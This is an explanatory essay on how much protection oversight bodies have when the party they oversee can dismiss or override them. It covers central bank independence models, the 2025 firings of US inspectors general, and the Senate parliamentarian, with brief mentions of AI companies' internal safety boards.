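# How durable are safety referees whose authority the overseen party can revoke?

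## What a revocable referee is and why anyone obeys one

A referee is a person or body that judges whether another party, the overseen party, has kept to a rule, or that may block what that party wants to do. In sport, the referee usually answers to the league that hired them, so a losing team cannot dismiss them. A referee is revocable if the overseen party, or whoever controls it, can end the referee's authority, either because the law allows it or because nobody is in a position to stop it.

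Public life has many referees of this kind. US presidents can dismiss the inspectors general who audit federal departments. A US Senate majority can disregard the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules. A legislature that made a central bank independent by statute can repeal the statute. More recently, OpenAI, Anthropic and some other AI developers have set up boards, trusts, committees and written safety policies to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. The companies wrote most of these arrangements themselves and kept ways of changing them.

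An overseen party that dislikes a ruling could get rid of the referee who made it. The usual explanation for why it obeys instead is the override cost, which is everything it would lose by removing, overriding or bypassing the referee, such as votes, money, staff, reputation or months in court. As long as obeying a ruling would hurt the party less than that, obeying is the better choice.

On the website stickK, for example, dieters and others sign contracts with themselves, often with money at stake, and name a friend as referee. They can change or remove the referee freely until the friend accepts the invitation, but after that they have to contact a member of staff. If they remove the referee and name nobody else, the contract remains but its label changes to "On Your Honor". Under stickK's *Terms and Conditions of Commitment Contract*, a referee's report of failure counts as failure even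 if the user has reported success. A dieter can still remove the referee by messaging staff and perhaps having an awkward conversation with the friend. That takes little effort, but it may be enough to deter the dieter on an ordinary evening.

Before stickK existed, one of its founders had a weight contract with a friend from graduate school. The friend regained some weight and owed $15,000. The founder took the money because he reasoned that no later contract would have worked if he had refused it. Eventually the two ended the arrangement by mutual agreement, and the founder gained 15 pounds over the next five months. Protecting later contracts gave him a reason to enforce the penalty, but it didn't keep the contract in place once both of them wanted to end it.

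### Six ways to undo a referee

Dismissal is the obvious way to be rid of a referee, and often it is not the cheapest.

| Way | What the overseen party does | A dieter's version |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Dismisses the referee or declines to reappoint them | Drops the friend from the contract |
| Override | Keeps the referee but sets a particular ruling aside | Keeps the stake after the friend has reported failure |
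| Bypass | Arranges matters so that nobody asks the referee | Lets the contract lapse just before the holidays |
| Rule change | Rewrites the standard that the referee applies | Raises the target weight by ten pounds |
| Withholding | Cuts the referee's money, staff or information | Keeps the friend away from the scales |
| Compliant appointment | Fills the post with someone who will not object | Names a friend who always says yes |

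Politicians have used several of these methods on central banks. Lohmann (2003) observes in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, an essay on why governments respect monetary institutions they could abolish, that politicians change the bank's founding law, fire its head or pressure the head to comply. Some methods are much more visible than others. A politician who fires a central banker for disobeying can hardly claim it was a misunderstanding, and the dismissal makes the front page. But if the bank misses a money supply target, only a small circle of specialists will notice, because most voters do not know the target exists.

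So how hard it is to override a referee depends on the route. A law against firing a governor does not restrict who gets the job next, and an auditor with a guaranteed term of office can do little without access to the accounts.

### Protection on paper and in practice

The weakest protection is a norm, a shared expectation that the overseen party will leave the referee alone. A norm has no legal text that a court could enforce. If the overseen party breaks it, the consequences depend on how other people choose to respond, which can range from doing nothing to imposing severe penalties.

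If a statute protects the referee, courts can enforce that protection until the legislature repeals it. A common form is for-cause protection, which allows an official to be dismissed only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. The statute is stronger when the overseen party is a president, who cannot repeal it alone. When the overseen party is a parliamentary majority, the statute is in effect a promise that the majority can break once it has passed a repeal.

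Neither side of a contract can change the terms without the other, and a court settles disputes. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, argued in his lecture *The Institutions of Monetary Policy* (King, 2004) that people can make contracts because they believe the legal system is external to both parties, and that governments dealing with themselves have no such external system. An outside enforcer is a court, regulator, legislature or other body beyond the overseen party's control that can make it respect the referee. A contract provides one if the other party still exists, wants to sue and can afford to. The two sides can also agree to cancel the contract, as the dieters did.

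Constitutional protection usually takes more than an ordinary majority to undo, and it is also the hardest kind to set up. *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino, 2008) models the connection between the two. In the model, a government chooses how firmly to secure a promise, from administrative procedure through ordinary law to constitutional amendment, and breaking the promise is as hard as securing it was.

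These categories don't settle how independent a referee is in practice. Cargill, an economist at the University of Nevada, Reno, criticises research on central banks for confusing legal independence with actual independence. A governor with strong legal protection may still call the finance minister before every decision, and investors' trust may be enough to protect a governor who has no legal safeguards. Lohmann similarly argues that how a monetary institution works depends at least as much on norms and expectations, which are hard to observe, as on its formal rules.

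### The commitment problem

A party that can bind itself can usually release itself too. In the Renascence Editions text of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes holds that laws bind by the authority of whoever has the power to repeal them. He adds that the command to punish goes to public officers, since an offender "cannot be supposed will faithfully punish himself". This works for subjects under a sovereign but leaves open who punishes the sovereign.

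Much of the theory of revocable referees concerns central banks, because economists worked out the same difficulty in detail for monetary policy. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic statement in 1977. Suppose a government promises low inflation, and workers and firms believe it and sign wage contracts. A little unexpected inflation would then make labour cheaper in real terms and raise employment, so the government has a reason to break its promise. Workers anticipate this and negotiate higher wages to cover the inflation they expect. The central bank must then either supply that inflation or let unemployment rise, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Even a perfectly benevolent government faces this temptation, because it arises from wages being set before inflation is, and elections make it stronger.

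One remedy is to hand the decision to someone else. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed a "conservative" central banker, one who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Governments have given similar reasons for setting up independent regulators. Gilardi (2007), who compared regulators with central banks across Western Europe, lists the wish to make promises credible and the wish of politicians in office to constrain later majorities. He also found patterns in the data that these reasons do not explain well.

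A government that hands the decision to a banker can still dismiss the banker when it wants to break its promise. King says that such devices only move the problem one step back, since a government can abandon a rule, fire a banker or rewrite a contract. He gives an example from a few weeks earlier, when the European Union's finance ministers suspended the procedure for punishing excessive deficits while it was being applied to France and Germany. The ministers had the power to enforce the procedure, but their own governments had agreed to it and were bound by it.

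### Lohmann's central banker

In 1992 the political scientist Susanne Lohmann published a model that assumes the gap exists and works out what follows. A policymaker appoints a conservative central banker but can still dismiss or overrule the banker by incurring a positive, finite penalty. Wage-setters form their expectations, a shock hits the economy, and the banker chooses a policy. The policymaker then either accepts the policy or overrides it and incurs the penalty.

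When the shock is small, the banker's choice is close to what the policymaker wants. Overriding it would do the policymaker more harm than good, so the banker does what the banker thinks best. In a severe slump, a conservative banker would prefer to respond less than the policymaker wants, and the difference would do enough harm to justify an override. The banker anticipates this and moves towards the policymaker's preferred policy, just far enough that an override is no longer worthwhile.

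In equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other does, no override or dismissal takes place. The bank still gives way, in Lohmann's later summary, "not all the time, and not all the way, but some". The general name for this behaviour, in which a referee softens its rulings to avoid override or removal, is anticipatory accommodation.

In the model, a zero or infinite cost of overriding the banker does worse than a cost in between. If the cost is zero, the banker has no independence and the promise of low inflation is worthless, while an infinite cost means the banker will keep fighting inflation through a depression. Lohmann complains that other economists had tended to assume one extreme or the other, and calls it "just plain silly" to think that the US Federal Reserve's independence is open to revision every day.

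Lohmann sees accommodation as a virtue because it allows flexibility without a public fight. That judgement depends on a feature of monetary policy that may not carry over to safety. In a slump, the government's urgent wish for easier money is often a good sign that easier money is needed. A company's urgent wish to launch a product is some evidence about revenue and competitors, but very little about whether the product is dangerous. Because the mechanism is the same in both cases, a safety referee would give way at moments when there may be no safety reason to do so.

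### An illustration with invented numbers

A much simpler version of Lohmann's model illustrates how its parts interact. The numbers do not come from any real case.

Suppose that a referee can delay a company's launch. Let d be the distance between the ruling and what the company wants, in months of delay. The company loses s·d² from the ruling, so each further month hurts more than the last, and s measures how much is at stake. Overriding the referee costs the company c. The company will live with the ruling as long as s·d² is no greater than c, which means that the referee can sustain only

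d ≤ √(c/s).

With c fixed at 4, the referee's room looks like this:

| Stakes (s) | Longest delay that the referee can sustain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months |
| 4 | 1 month |
| 16 | half a month |

Suppose a referee thinks every launch needs three weeks (about 0.75 months) of extra testing. When s is 1 or 4, the referee orders three weeks and the company complies. When s is 16, the company would lose 9 by accepting three weeks but only 4 by overriding the referee. The referee foresees this and orders two weeks. The company complies because it then loses exactly 4 and has nothing to gain from an override.

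If the override cost stays the same, each fourfold rise in the stakes, s, halves the longest delay a referee can impose. If s rises from 1 to 16, the override cost would have to rise from 4 to 64 to keep that delay at the original two months. A company can therefore leave its safety rules unchanged and still end up with a much weaker referee because a launch has become more valuable.

The example also shows that a lack of overrides is weak evidence of a referee's independence. The company obeyed at all three levels of stakes, but in the last case the referee had already cut the testing by a week. Someone who saw only this record could not tell this referee from one that honestly thought two weeks was enough. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as early drafts, dissents, what the referee ordered when little was at stake, or what former members say after they leave. Counts of dismissed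 central bank governors are a weak measure of independence for the same reason.

To make the example more realistic, c should be read as the cost of the overseen party's lowest-cost way around the referee. If firing the referee costs 4 but rewriting the rule costs 1, the room at s = 1 is one month, and stronger protection against firing does not increase it. Real overseen parties also sometimes override or dismiss their referees, which doesn't happen in the example because both sides are well informed and calculating. When it does happen, somebody has probably misjudged the costs, or the referee preferred a public defeat to a quiet concession, or the overseen party wanted the fight. The overrides reported in newspapers are therefore an unrepresentative sample of all the times a referee lost.

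### McCallum's objection and the replies

The argument so far has assumed that an override cost exists, an assumption the economist Bennett McCallum questioned. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) he argued that if a government has no means of binding itself, then the government and its central bank taken together have none either. Contracts between the two, he wrote, "merely relocate" the motive for breaking promises. It follows, as Perino points out, that a government able to commit itself to delegation could use the same means to commit itself to the policy, and would not need the central banker.

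The other "fallacy" McCallum identified was the belief that a central bank with no binding device must give in to the temptation to inflate. He thought it could choose not to. King found this attractive but thin, because it does not explain why some countries resist the temptation in some periods and others do not.

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, put the second fallacy into a formal model. The government announces terms for the banker, the private sector sets wages, and the government may then change the terms at a "reappointment cost" that grows with the square of the change. Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, a reply that reuses Jensen's title, restates the result compactly. Call the excess inflation without delegation b. With delegation it falls to

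b / (1 + φΛ²),

where φ is the weight of the reappointment cost in the government's calculations. Λ is a number above 1 that rises with how much the government cares about output and how strongly surprise inflation moves it. If Λ is 2 and φ is 1, inflation drops to a fifth of b. If φ is 10, it drops to about a fortieth. It never reaches zero unless φ is infinite. *The Time Inconsistency of Delegation-Based Time Inconsistency Solutions in Monetary Policy* comes to the same verdict in a dynamic model: reappointment costs solve the problem only for a government with an infinite aversion to changing the banker's contract.

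Jensen took this as bad news for delegation. It is if the referee must be perfectly credible, but a referee who removes four-fifths of a problem is still worth having.

His second finding is more troubling, because it shows that protecting the referee can weaken the overseen party's own reason to behave. This can happen when the game repeats and the government keeps its word only to protect its reputation. With delegation, a breach returns the country to moderate inflation instead of high inflation, so the government loses less by cheating. The immediate gain from cheating also shrinks, but by a smaller amount. With Λ at 2, a government acting alone keeps its promise if it values next period at least half as much as this one. Adding a banker with φ at 1 raises that threshold to five-sixths.

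Most replies to McCallum try to identify a source of real override costs. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini argued that the cost of changing the institution has to be high only until existing wage contracts expire. If undoing the arrangement takes longer than that, wage-setters will have adjusted and will no longer be surprised. Alberto Alesina observed that dismissing a conservative banker is institutionally harder than going back on an announcement.

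Other researchers looked to the division of power. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, argue that political institutions can slow the rewriting of a delegation contract, make it less rewarding, or prevent it altogether, and they give the European Central Bank as an example. Keefer and Stasavage (2003), in *The limits of delegation*, find that multiple veto players (actors who must consent to a change) can make promises more credible, depending on conditions such as who controls the agenda. An overseen party made up of several parties with different interests has trouble agreeing to dismiss its referee.

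Rotondi's own reply is that Jensen considered only the government's reputation. A banker who expects to be in office for years may build one too, and wage-setters may come to believe the banker's inflation target whatever the government does. A high reappointment cost can then be enough, even if it isn't prohibitive. Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, likewise argue that with such costs more economies can sustain zero inflation than could without delegation. These replies don't resolve a worry raised by Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff, who noted that a government could compensate the banker for inflating, perhaps in secret, and nobody outside would see that the terms had changed.

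Perino starts from McCallum's premise and gives delegation no special advantage. A government promises to pay a firm for finishing a project but would rather not pay once the work is done. It can arrange for breaking the promise to cost it c, and it will then pay only if the payment costs no more than c. The same ceiling applies if an official decides the payment. The official awards whatever seems right up to the ceiling and never goes above it, because officials dislike being overruled. If everyone knows in advance what the right payment is, the official adds nothing, and McCallum is right. If the value of the project is uncertain, the official can pay less for a bad project while the ceiling still reassures firms with good ones. This makes binding itself more worthwhile for the government, so it chooses a higher c than it otherwise would.

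In Jensen's framework, as Perino summarises it, delegation has no effect unless overriding the delegate would hurt the delegating party more than breaking the promise directly. If a company would suffer no more from dismissing its safety committee than from ignoring its own safety policy, the committee adds little to the policy beyond the committee's judgement.

### Who makes the overseen party pay

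Lohmann's 2003 essay gives the fullest account of where the extra penalty for interfering with an institution comes from. She attributes it to an audience of people who notice when a politician interferes and can hurt the politician for it. Voters can turn a government out, unions can demand higher wages, investors can move their money abroad, and other politicians can stop cooperating on unrelated business. Setting up an institution draws a public line, so many people can agree in advance on what counts as a breach. She contrasts a couple who say yes before a priest and their relatives with a man who asks a woman in a restaurant how she would feel about marrying him, and who can later argue about what he meant.

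Audiences seldom have both the power to punish a breach and the ability to judge it. Voters can remove a government, but they notice only simple events, such as a firing or a devaluation, and won't follow an explanation of why a particular breach was justified. Bankers, union negotiators and academic economists can follow the explanation and forgive a reasonable exception, but they are too few to swing an election.

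Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had several audiences. Voters watched inflation. Specialists watched the annual money-supply target, which the bank regularly missed and explained, with no harm to its reputation. The governments of the German states paid little attention to inflation but guarded their right to appoint most of the bank's council, and the parliamentary chamber they controlled had to consent to any change in the bank's law. The federal government still restructured the central banking system in 1957 and again in 1992. Each time it got roughly what it wanted, after delay and some political damage, and the German economy was not disturbed. Lohmann calls this a *Sollbruchstelle*, an engineering term for the part of a machine designed to break first so that the rest survives.

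The Bundesbank later served as a model for the European Central Bank. Lohmann doubts that copying a charter is enough, because the state governments, wage negotiators and voters who made it risky to meddle with the Bundesbank were not in the charter.

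## US inspectors general and the firings of 2025

Inspectors general work inside US federal agencies, where they audit programmes, investigate misconduct by employees, contractors and grant recipients, and recommend changes. Seventy of them work under federal statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). They can subpoena documents, hire their own staff and read agency records. An agency head cannot forbid an audit, except in some cases on national security grounds.

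An inspector general cannot order an agency to do anything, so much depends on who receives the findings. Inspectors report to both the head of their agency and Congress. The agency head can fix a problem quickly but may prefer to keep it quiet. Congress can hold hearings and change budgets but sees little of an agency's daily work. Both receive a summary of the inspector's work twice a year. Inspectors report especially serious problems to the agency head immediately, and the head then has seven days to send the report to Congress unaltered.

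Inspectors general report to both the executive branch and Congress, which makes them harder to silence, but only the executive branch can fire most of them. The president appoints half of them, with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the rest. Whoever appoints an inspector can generally remove them, though the terms vary considerably.

| Inspector general of | Who can dismiss them | Main condition |
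|---|---|---|
| Cabinet departments and larger agencies (33 posts) | The president | 30 days' written notice to Congress, with detailed reasons |
| Smaller agencies with a single head | The agency head | The same notice |
| Smaller agencies run by a board | Two-thirds of the board | The same notice |
| The Postal Service | Seven of the nine postal governors and three regulatory commissioners | Only for cause, such as neglect of duty |
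| The Capitol Police | Every voting member of the police board | A written explanation to Congress |

In this table, only the Postal Service's inspector general has for-cause protection. The inspectors general in the top row, who oversee the largest departments, are covered by a rule requiring notice before removal.

### How the protections accumulated

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978. Judge Ana Reyes, who later heard the case about the 2025 firings, traced the law to public anger over Watergate, according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025). The law also grew out of problems at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators had found widespread mismanagement and weak auditing. Congress gave that department an inspector general in 1976, and the 1978 Act extended the idea to 12 agencies. A Senate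 committee argued that auditors have a built-in conflict of interest when they work for the person whose programmes they audit. The Act still let the president dismiss an inspector general, as long as the president told Congress why.

Ronald Reagan used that power on 20 January 1981, the day he took office, to remove all 15 inspectors then serving. Officials testified that nobody had examined the inspectors' performance or told Congress or the incoming department heads, according to *Review of Circumstances of the Mass Removal of Statutory Inspectors General* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The officials' reason for the removals was that a new president may dismiss his predecessor's appointees.

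Members of both parties complained, and Reagan then renominated five of the people he had removed. The controversy faded after that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025). L. H. Fountain, who chaired the responsible House committee, said the renominations had eased his concerns, although he thought the dismissals had done lasting damage by making inspectors look like political appointees. Congress didn't change the removal rule, but a norm developed instead, and the next six presidents left the inspectors in place when they took office.

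The Inspector General Reform Act of 2008 turned part of the norm into law by requiring a president to give Congress written notice 30 days before removing an inspector. The delay was meant to let Congress ask what would happen to the inspector's open investigations, and perhaps object. The Act also set up the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which trains inspectors, runs their shared website and investigates complaints against them. Barack Obama gave notice in June 2009, when he removed Gerald Walpin, the inspector for the agency that runs national volunteer programmes.

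Donald Trump removed or replaced two permanent and two acting inspectors general within two months in spring 2020, according to *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (Garvey, 2021). He notified Congress before removing the two permanent ones, who covered the intelligence agencies and the State Department, but gave no reason beyond a loss of confidence. At the Department of Transportation, he replaced the acting inspector general with Howard Elliott, who was also running the department's pipeline safety agency and so would have been auditing his own work.

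The 2020 removals exposed another gap, which the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* discusses. If a president puts an inspector on administrative leave, the inspector stops working that day, and it was unclear whether the notice rule covered leave.

Congress responded to each of these moves with legislation in 2022. The president's notice now had to give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". The president could not put an inspector on leave during the 30-day notice period without a specific finding that the inspector might be a threat to employees or to the government's interests. An acting inspector had to come from within the inspector general community, which would have ruled out an appointment like Elliott's. Within 15 days of a removal, the acting inspector had to tell Congress what work the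 office had under way.

Joe Biden was the first president to dismiss an inspector general under the stricter rule. In March 2024 he notified Congress that he would remove Martin Dickman, the inspector general for the Railroad Retirement Board, and described a misconduct investigation of him. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican and longtime supporter of inspectors general, thought the explanation still lacked enough detail.

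By 2025, the law governed when a president could dismiss an inspector general, the letter that had to come first, and who could serve as a temporary successor, but it did not limit the president's reasons. A letter explaining in enough detail that the president wanted someone more sympathetic would arguably have complied.

### The emails of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of Trump's second term, the leadership of the White House personnel office sent nearly identical two-sentence emails dismissing more than a dozen inspectors general. The emails gave "changing priorities" as the reason, and Congress had received no notice of the dismissals. The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to their devices, networks and buildings, according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file on the lawsuit that followed.

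Hannibal "Mike" Ware, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration and chair of the inspectors' council, replied the same day, telling the White House that the council did not believe the emails were legally sufficient to dismiss Senate-confirmed inspectors. His reply made no practical difference, since he too had lost access to his office.

When reporters asked Trump about the dismissals, he called them "a very standard thing to do". He said he didn't know the inspectors but that some people thought some of them were unfair or not doing their jobs. The White House described the inspectors as "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*.

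Counts of the dismissals differ. Government Executive counts 17 in January 2025, while the Congressional Research Service's primer gives 18 for the early part of the term. Later dismissals brought the total to more than 20 by October 2026.

### *Storch v. Hegseth*

Eight of the inspectors sued on 12 February 2025. They had worked at the Departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, Health and Human Services, State, Agriculture, Education and Labor, and at the Small Business Administration. The case, Storch v. Hegseth, is named after Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense. The inspectors argued that the president had broken the Act twice, by giving Congress no notice and no case-specific reasons. They asked the court to declare that they still held their posts, stop the agencies from obstructing them, and award back pay.

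At a hearing in March, Judge Reyes was already worried that if she reinstated the inspectors general, their agencies could put them on leave and the president could remove them properly a month later. But she was also uncomfortable with letting a president break the law without consequence.

Reyes denied the injunction on 24 September 2025. She wrote that it was "obvious" that the president had violated the Act, and she praised each of the eight inspectors by name, writing that they "deserved better from their government". But a court will order someone back to work only to prevent irreparable harm, which money cannot make good later. Nobody disputed that the president could dismiss the inspectors after giving notice, so the Act gave them at most another 30 days in office, and losing those days did not meet the test.

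The government argued that even the notice rule unconstitutionally intruded on the president's powers. Reyes assumed for the sake of argument that the rule was valid, found that the inspectors would lose anyway, and put off deciding the constitutional question and the claim for back pay.

### Why the notice rule was cheap to break

To remove an inspector under the rule, a president must write a letter giving reasons that opponents can check, then wait 30 days while the inspector keeps working and members of Congress ask questions. A president who ignores the rule can remove the inspector the same day and face a lawsuit afterwards, which can cost the government only money if the court will not reinstate anyone.

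Thirty days' pay is a small sum. If an inspector earns an illustrative $200,000 a year, it comes to about $16,000, or roughly $130,000 for all eight plaintiffs. A court might instead award pay from the day of the dismissal until a lawful removal, which would be more, but the government, not the president, would pay it.

The legal penalty for skipping the Act's required notice may therefore be milder than the political consequences of giving it. Reyes's reasoning makes this hard to fix through litigation, because it relies on how little the Act guarantees an inspector, which is about 30 more days in office. An inspector with a fixed term and for-cause protection would lose years in office through an unlawful dismissal, and would have a much better argument that the harm was irreparable.

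The rule served to alert an audience, Congress, a month before a removal, and left it to decide whether to penalize the president. In 2025 members of both parties objected, but Congress imposed no penalty, and the Senate later confirmed replacements. As with Lohmann's central banks, the rule gave little protection once its audience declined to punish a breach.

The rule still had some effect in earlier years, when Obama, Biden and Trump in his first term all notified Congress. Trump obeyed the weaker rule in 2020 and disregarded the stricter one in 2025, so the wording of the statute cannot explain the change. Stricter wording may have made compliance less attractive, since detailed reasons for 17 dismissals would have taken a lot of work to write and been easy to attack. The record doesn't show whether anyone in the White House reasoned this way.

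### The claims for back pay

Reyes had paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over a president's power to fire a federal trade commissioner. The Court ruled in June 2026, and the two sides reported back to Reyes on 13 July. A week later she told them to request a conference by 3 August, ahead of motions for summary judgment, in which each side asks the judge to decide the case without a trial. As of 22 July 2026, 18 months after the emails, the docket showed no relief for the inspectors.

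The fired inspectors general can take some encouragement from a related case. Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan, was fired in July 2025 by an email that cited the president's constitutional powers. She sued, and Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, considered whether Congress may limit the removal of such prosecutors. By statute, the government can dismiss them only for reasons that promote the efficiency of the service, and must give notice and a chance to respond. The judge held in October 2026 that the firing was unlawful and granted back pay, according to Law360's *Maurene Comey Illegally Fired, Entitled To Pay, Judge Holds*.

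At least one trial judge has awarded money for an unlawful dismissal since *Slaughter*. The inspectors' position is weaker than Comey's because the president appoints them directly, whereas the attorney general appoints prosecutors, and because the law protecting them restricts only the procedure for a dismissal, while hers also restricts the reasons. Furman's ruling also does not bind Reyes, who sits in a different district.

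### What happened to the offices

The 2025 firings removed inspectors general but left their offices and statutory powers intact. How much oversight the offices still provide depends on who leads them, how much money they have, and how willing their leaders are to publish bad news.

In November 2025 the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a left-leaning research group, found that most of the January vacancies had lasted more than eight months. The number of vacancies remained high into 2026, partly because of the pace at which the president nominated candidates and the Senate considered them. In the meantime, acting inspectors general ran the offices. They have the same legal powers as permanent ones, and many are career staff who take independence seriously. But an acting inspector general who hopes for the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who will fill it.

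Some acting inspectors general lost their posts after going to Congress. At the Department of Education, René Rocque told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts, and the president later put someone else in charge of the office. The president may lawfully do this if the replacement already works for an inspector general. In November 2025, the administration reportedly removed the acting inspector general at the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities described the removal as retaliation for trying to give information to Congress and federal prosecutors.

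The permanent replacements included people close to the officials they would oversee. Cheryl Mason had been a senior adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs before becoming that department's inspector general. Some offices also gained political appointees in management jobs below the inspector general, which the Congressional Research Service calls a marked departure from past practice.

In September 2025 the White House budget office also declined to release funds that Congress had appropriated for the inspectors' council. The council shut down for more than a month, and its website went offline, along with the sites it hosted for several inspectors. Many reports became hard to find, and the public lost some of the online forms for reporting fraud. The budget office released money in November. Around the time the council closed, good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties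 were warning that the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers and watchdogs (Newhouse, 2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*).

This did not require dismissing an inspector, and the notice rule did not apply. In 2026 a bill before Congress proposed going further and dismantling the council. The Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs* (2026) argues against the bill.

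The best figures on output come from *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, an investigation by Katz and Alms (2026) for the news site NOTUS. They compared the first half of the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to March 2026) with the same months in 2020 to 2024. Inspectors at cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits on average and about a quarter fewer investigative reports. The larger fall was in the work most likely to embarrass an individual official, because investigations usually concern particular people, while audits usually examine a programme.

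The firings don't account for the whole decline. Inspectors' offices also lost staff and money in cuts that affected the whole executive branch, and a government shutdown took up about six weeks of the period. The figures show that oversight fell, but not how much of the fall came from fear. Counting reports also can't detect anticipatory accommodation, such as choosing safer subjects or milder words.

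### A report the president disliked

One case from 2026 goes against the general picture. In September Platte Moring, the Pentagon's inspector general, published a report with two other inspectors on the war with Iran that had begun in February. Trump had nominated Moring, and Hegseth had endorsed the nomination. The report put the war's cost at $33.4 billion up to late June and described damage to hundreds of buildings at US bases. It also found "strategic inventory shortfalls" in munitions, which Hegseth and other officials had denied. Trump called the claim of shortfalls "mostly fake news".

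Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, says in *Inspectors General Live!* (2026) that this happened because Congress required it. A 2013 statute calls for a quarterly report on any overseas military operation that lasts more than 60 days, so Moring didn't have to decide whether the war was a wise subject to investigate. If he had published nothing, the committees waiting for the report would have noticed. Hegseth might have tried to block it on national security grounds, but then both men would have had to explain themselves to Congress.

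The same law had already withstood a challenge in 2019, when Trump complained about these reports and told his acting defense secretary to stop them. Glenn Fine, then the acting inspector general, told senior officials that he had a legal duty to publish them and continued to do so. The White House later pushed Fine out, but his successors kept publishing them.

The duty to report therefore outlasted the inspector who defended it. It makes an inspector hard to bypass and keeps one from sparing the department by investigating something else. It does less to protect what the report says, because an inspector can meet the deadline with a bland report. One candid report is weak evidence that others will be candid.

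### The case for presidential control

The administration's argument begins with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to the president. Inspectors general work in the executive branch. On this view, a president who answers to voters for that branch must be able to choose who works in it, and Congress cannot attach conditions. Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, made this argument to Judge Reyes in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*. He called removal at will the "overwhelming default rule" and argued that inspectors general do not fall within its narrow exceptions. Florida and 19 other states also filed a brief supporting the government.

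For-cause protection also has a practical drawback. Inspectors can damage careers, so somebody has to be able to deal with one who is lazy, biased or abusive, and the protection could make it harder to dismiss a poor performer whose faults are real but difficult to prove. The system's internal discipline is slow. The council's Integrity Committee handles complaints against inspectors and their senior staff, and GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) reports that the committee received 16,245 complaints over four and a half years, which led to 460 cases for review and 15 completed investigations. Many of the complaints may have been groundless or outside the committee's remit, but GAO still called for stronger oversight and more consistent investigations.

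This supports a power to dismiss bad inspectors. It supports less strongly how the president used that power in 2025, because the emails contained no accusations of poor work, and the Act already allowed a president to dismiss an inspector and explain why. The constitutional argument doesn't depend on performance, so it would justify the dismissals even if all 17 inspectors had been excellent.

### What former inspectors propose

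Trump fired Mark Greenblatt, the Interior Department's inspector general, in January 2025. Greenblatt did not join the lawsuit, but he said he hoped Reyes's ruling would lead to stronger protections. The proposals made since then differ on what to protect.

The most familiar proposal in Congress would let a president dismiss an inspector general only for a defined good cause, and some versions add a fixed term. This would discourage unlawful firings. However, the government's constitutional case is aimed most directly at this kind of restriction, and the law would do little to protect inspectors general if a court struck it down.

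Other reforms concern the council. *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that a panel of the council's former leaders recommended changes to it in September 2026. Inspectors have also asked Congress several times to fund the council directly, because it now depends mainly on contributions from its members. Direct funding would make its budget more predictable, but would not by itself have prevented the 2025 shutdown, because the budget office was withholding money that Congress had already appropriated.

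In *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs*, Jay Lerner (2026), a former inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, describes inspectors as caught between the executive branch's priorities and their independence under the law. He expects the argument over how to fix this to reach a decisive point soon. Federal News Network's *Focus on how a ‘good’ inspector general performs* (2026), a commentary from the same month, proposes concrete factors for judging an inspector's work. If Congress adopted such a list, a president could still dismiss an inspector who scored well on it, but would find it harder to blame the inspector's performance. It would matter a great deal who did the scoring, because a president could also use a low score as a pretext for a dismissal with other motives.

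## The US Senate parliamentarian: advice that the majority can overrule

The US Senate parliamentarian has even less legal protection than an inspector general. The job has no fixed term, and no statute requires the Senate to give notice or reasons before dismissing the parliamentarian. Yet Elizabeth MacDonough, who took the post in 2012, has served under majority leaders from both parties, and she kept the job through the early summer of 2026 while the president was demanding that she be fired.

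The Senate created the office of parliamentarian in 1935, according to Ballotpedia's *Senate Parliamentarian*. The parliamentarian or a deputy advises the presiding officer, who is the vice president or, more often, a senator. When a senator objects that something breaks the rules, the parliamentarian tells the presiding officer what the rules and earlier decisions imply. The presiding officer then rules, and the senators can overturn that ruling, in most cases by a simple majority. Senators and reporters usually call this advice a "ruling", although only the presiding officer can make one.

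The majority leader chooses the parliamentarian and can dismiss the parliamentarian at any time, although the secretary of the Senate does the formal hiring, as Mahoning Matters explains. The majority can ignore the parliamentarian's advice, vote down a ruling that follows it, or replace the parliamentarian.

### The filibuster and the Byrd Rule

Most arguments about MacDonough concern how many votes a bill needs. Ending debate on an ordinary bill takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill that the majority supports, a tactic called the filibuster. *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) describes the main exception, budget reconciliation, which lets spending and tax bills pass with a simple majority.

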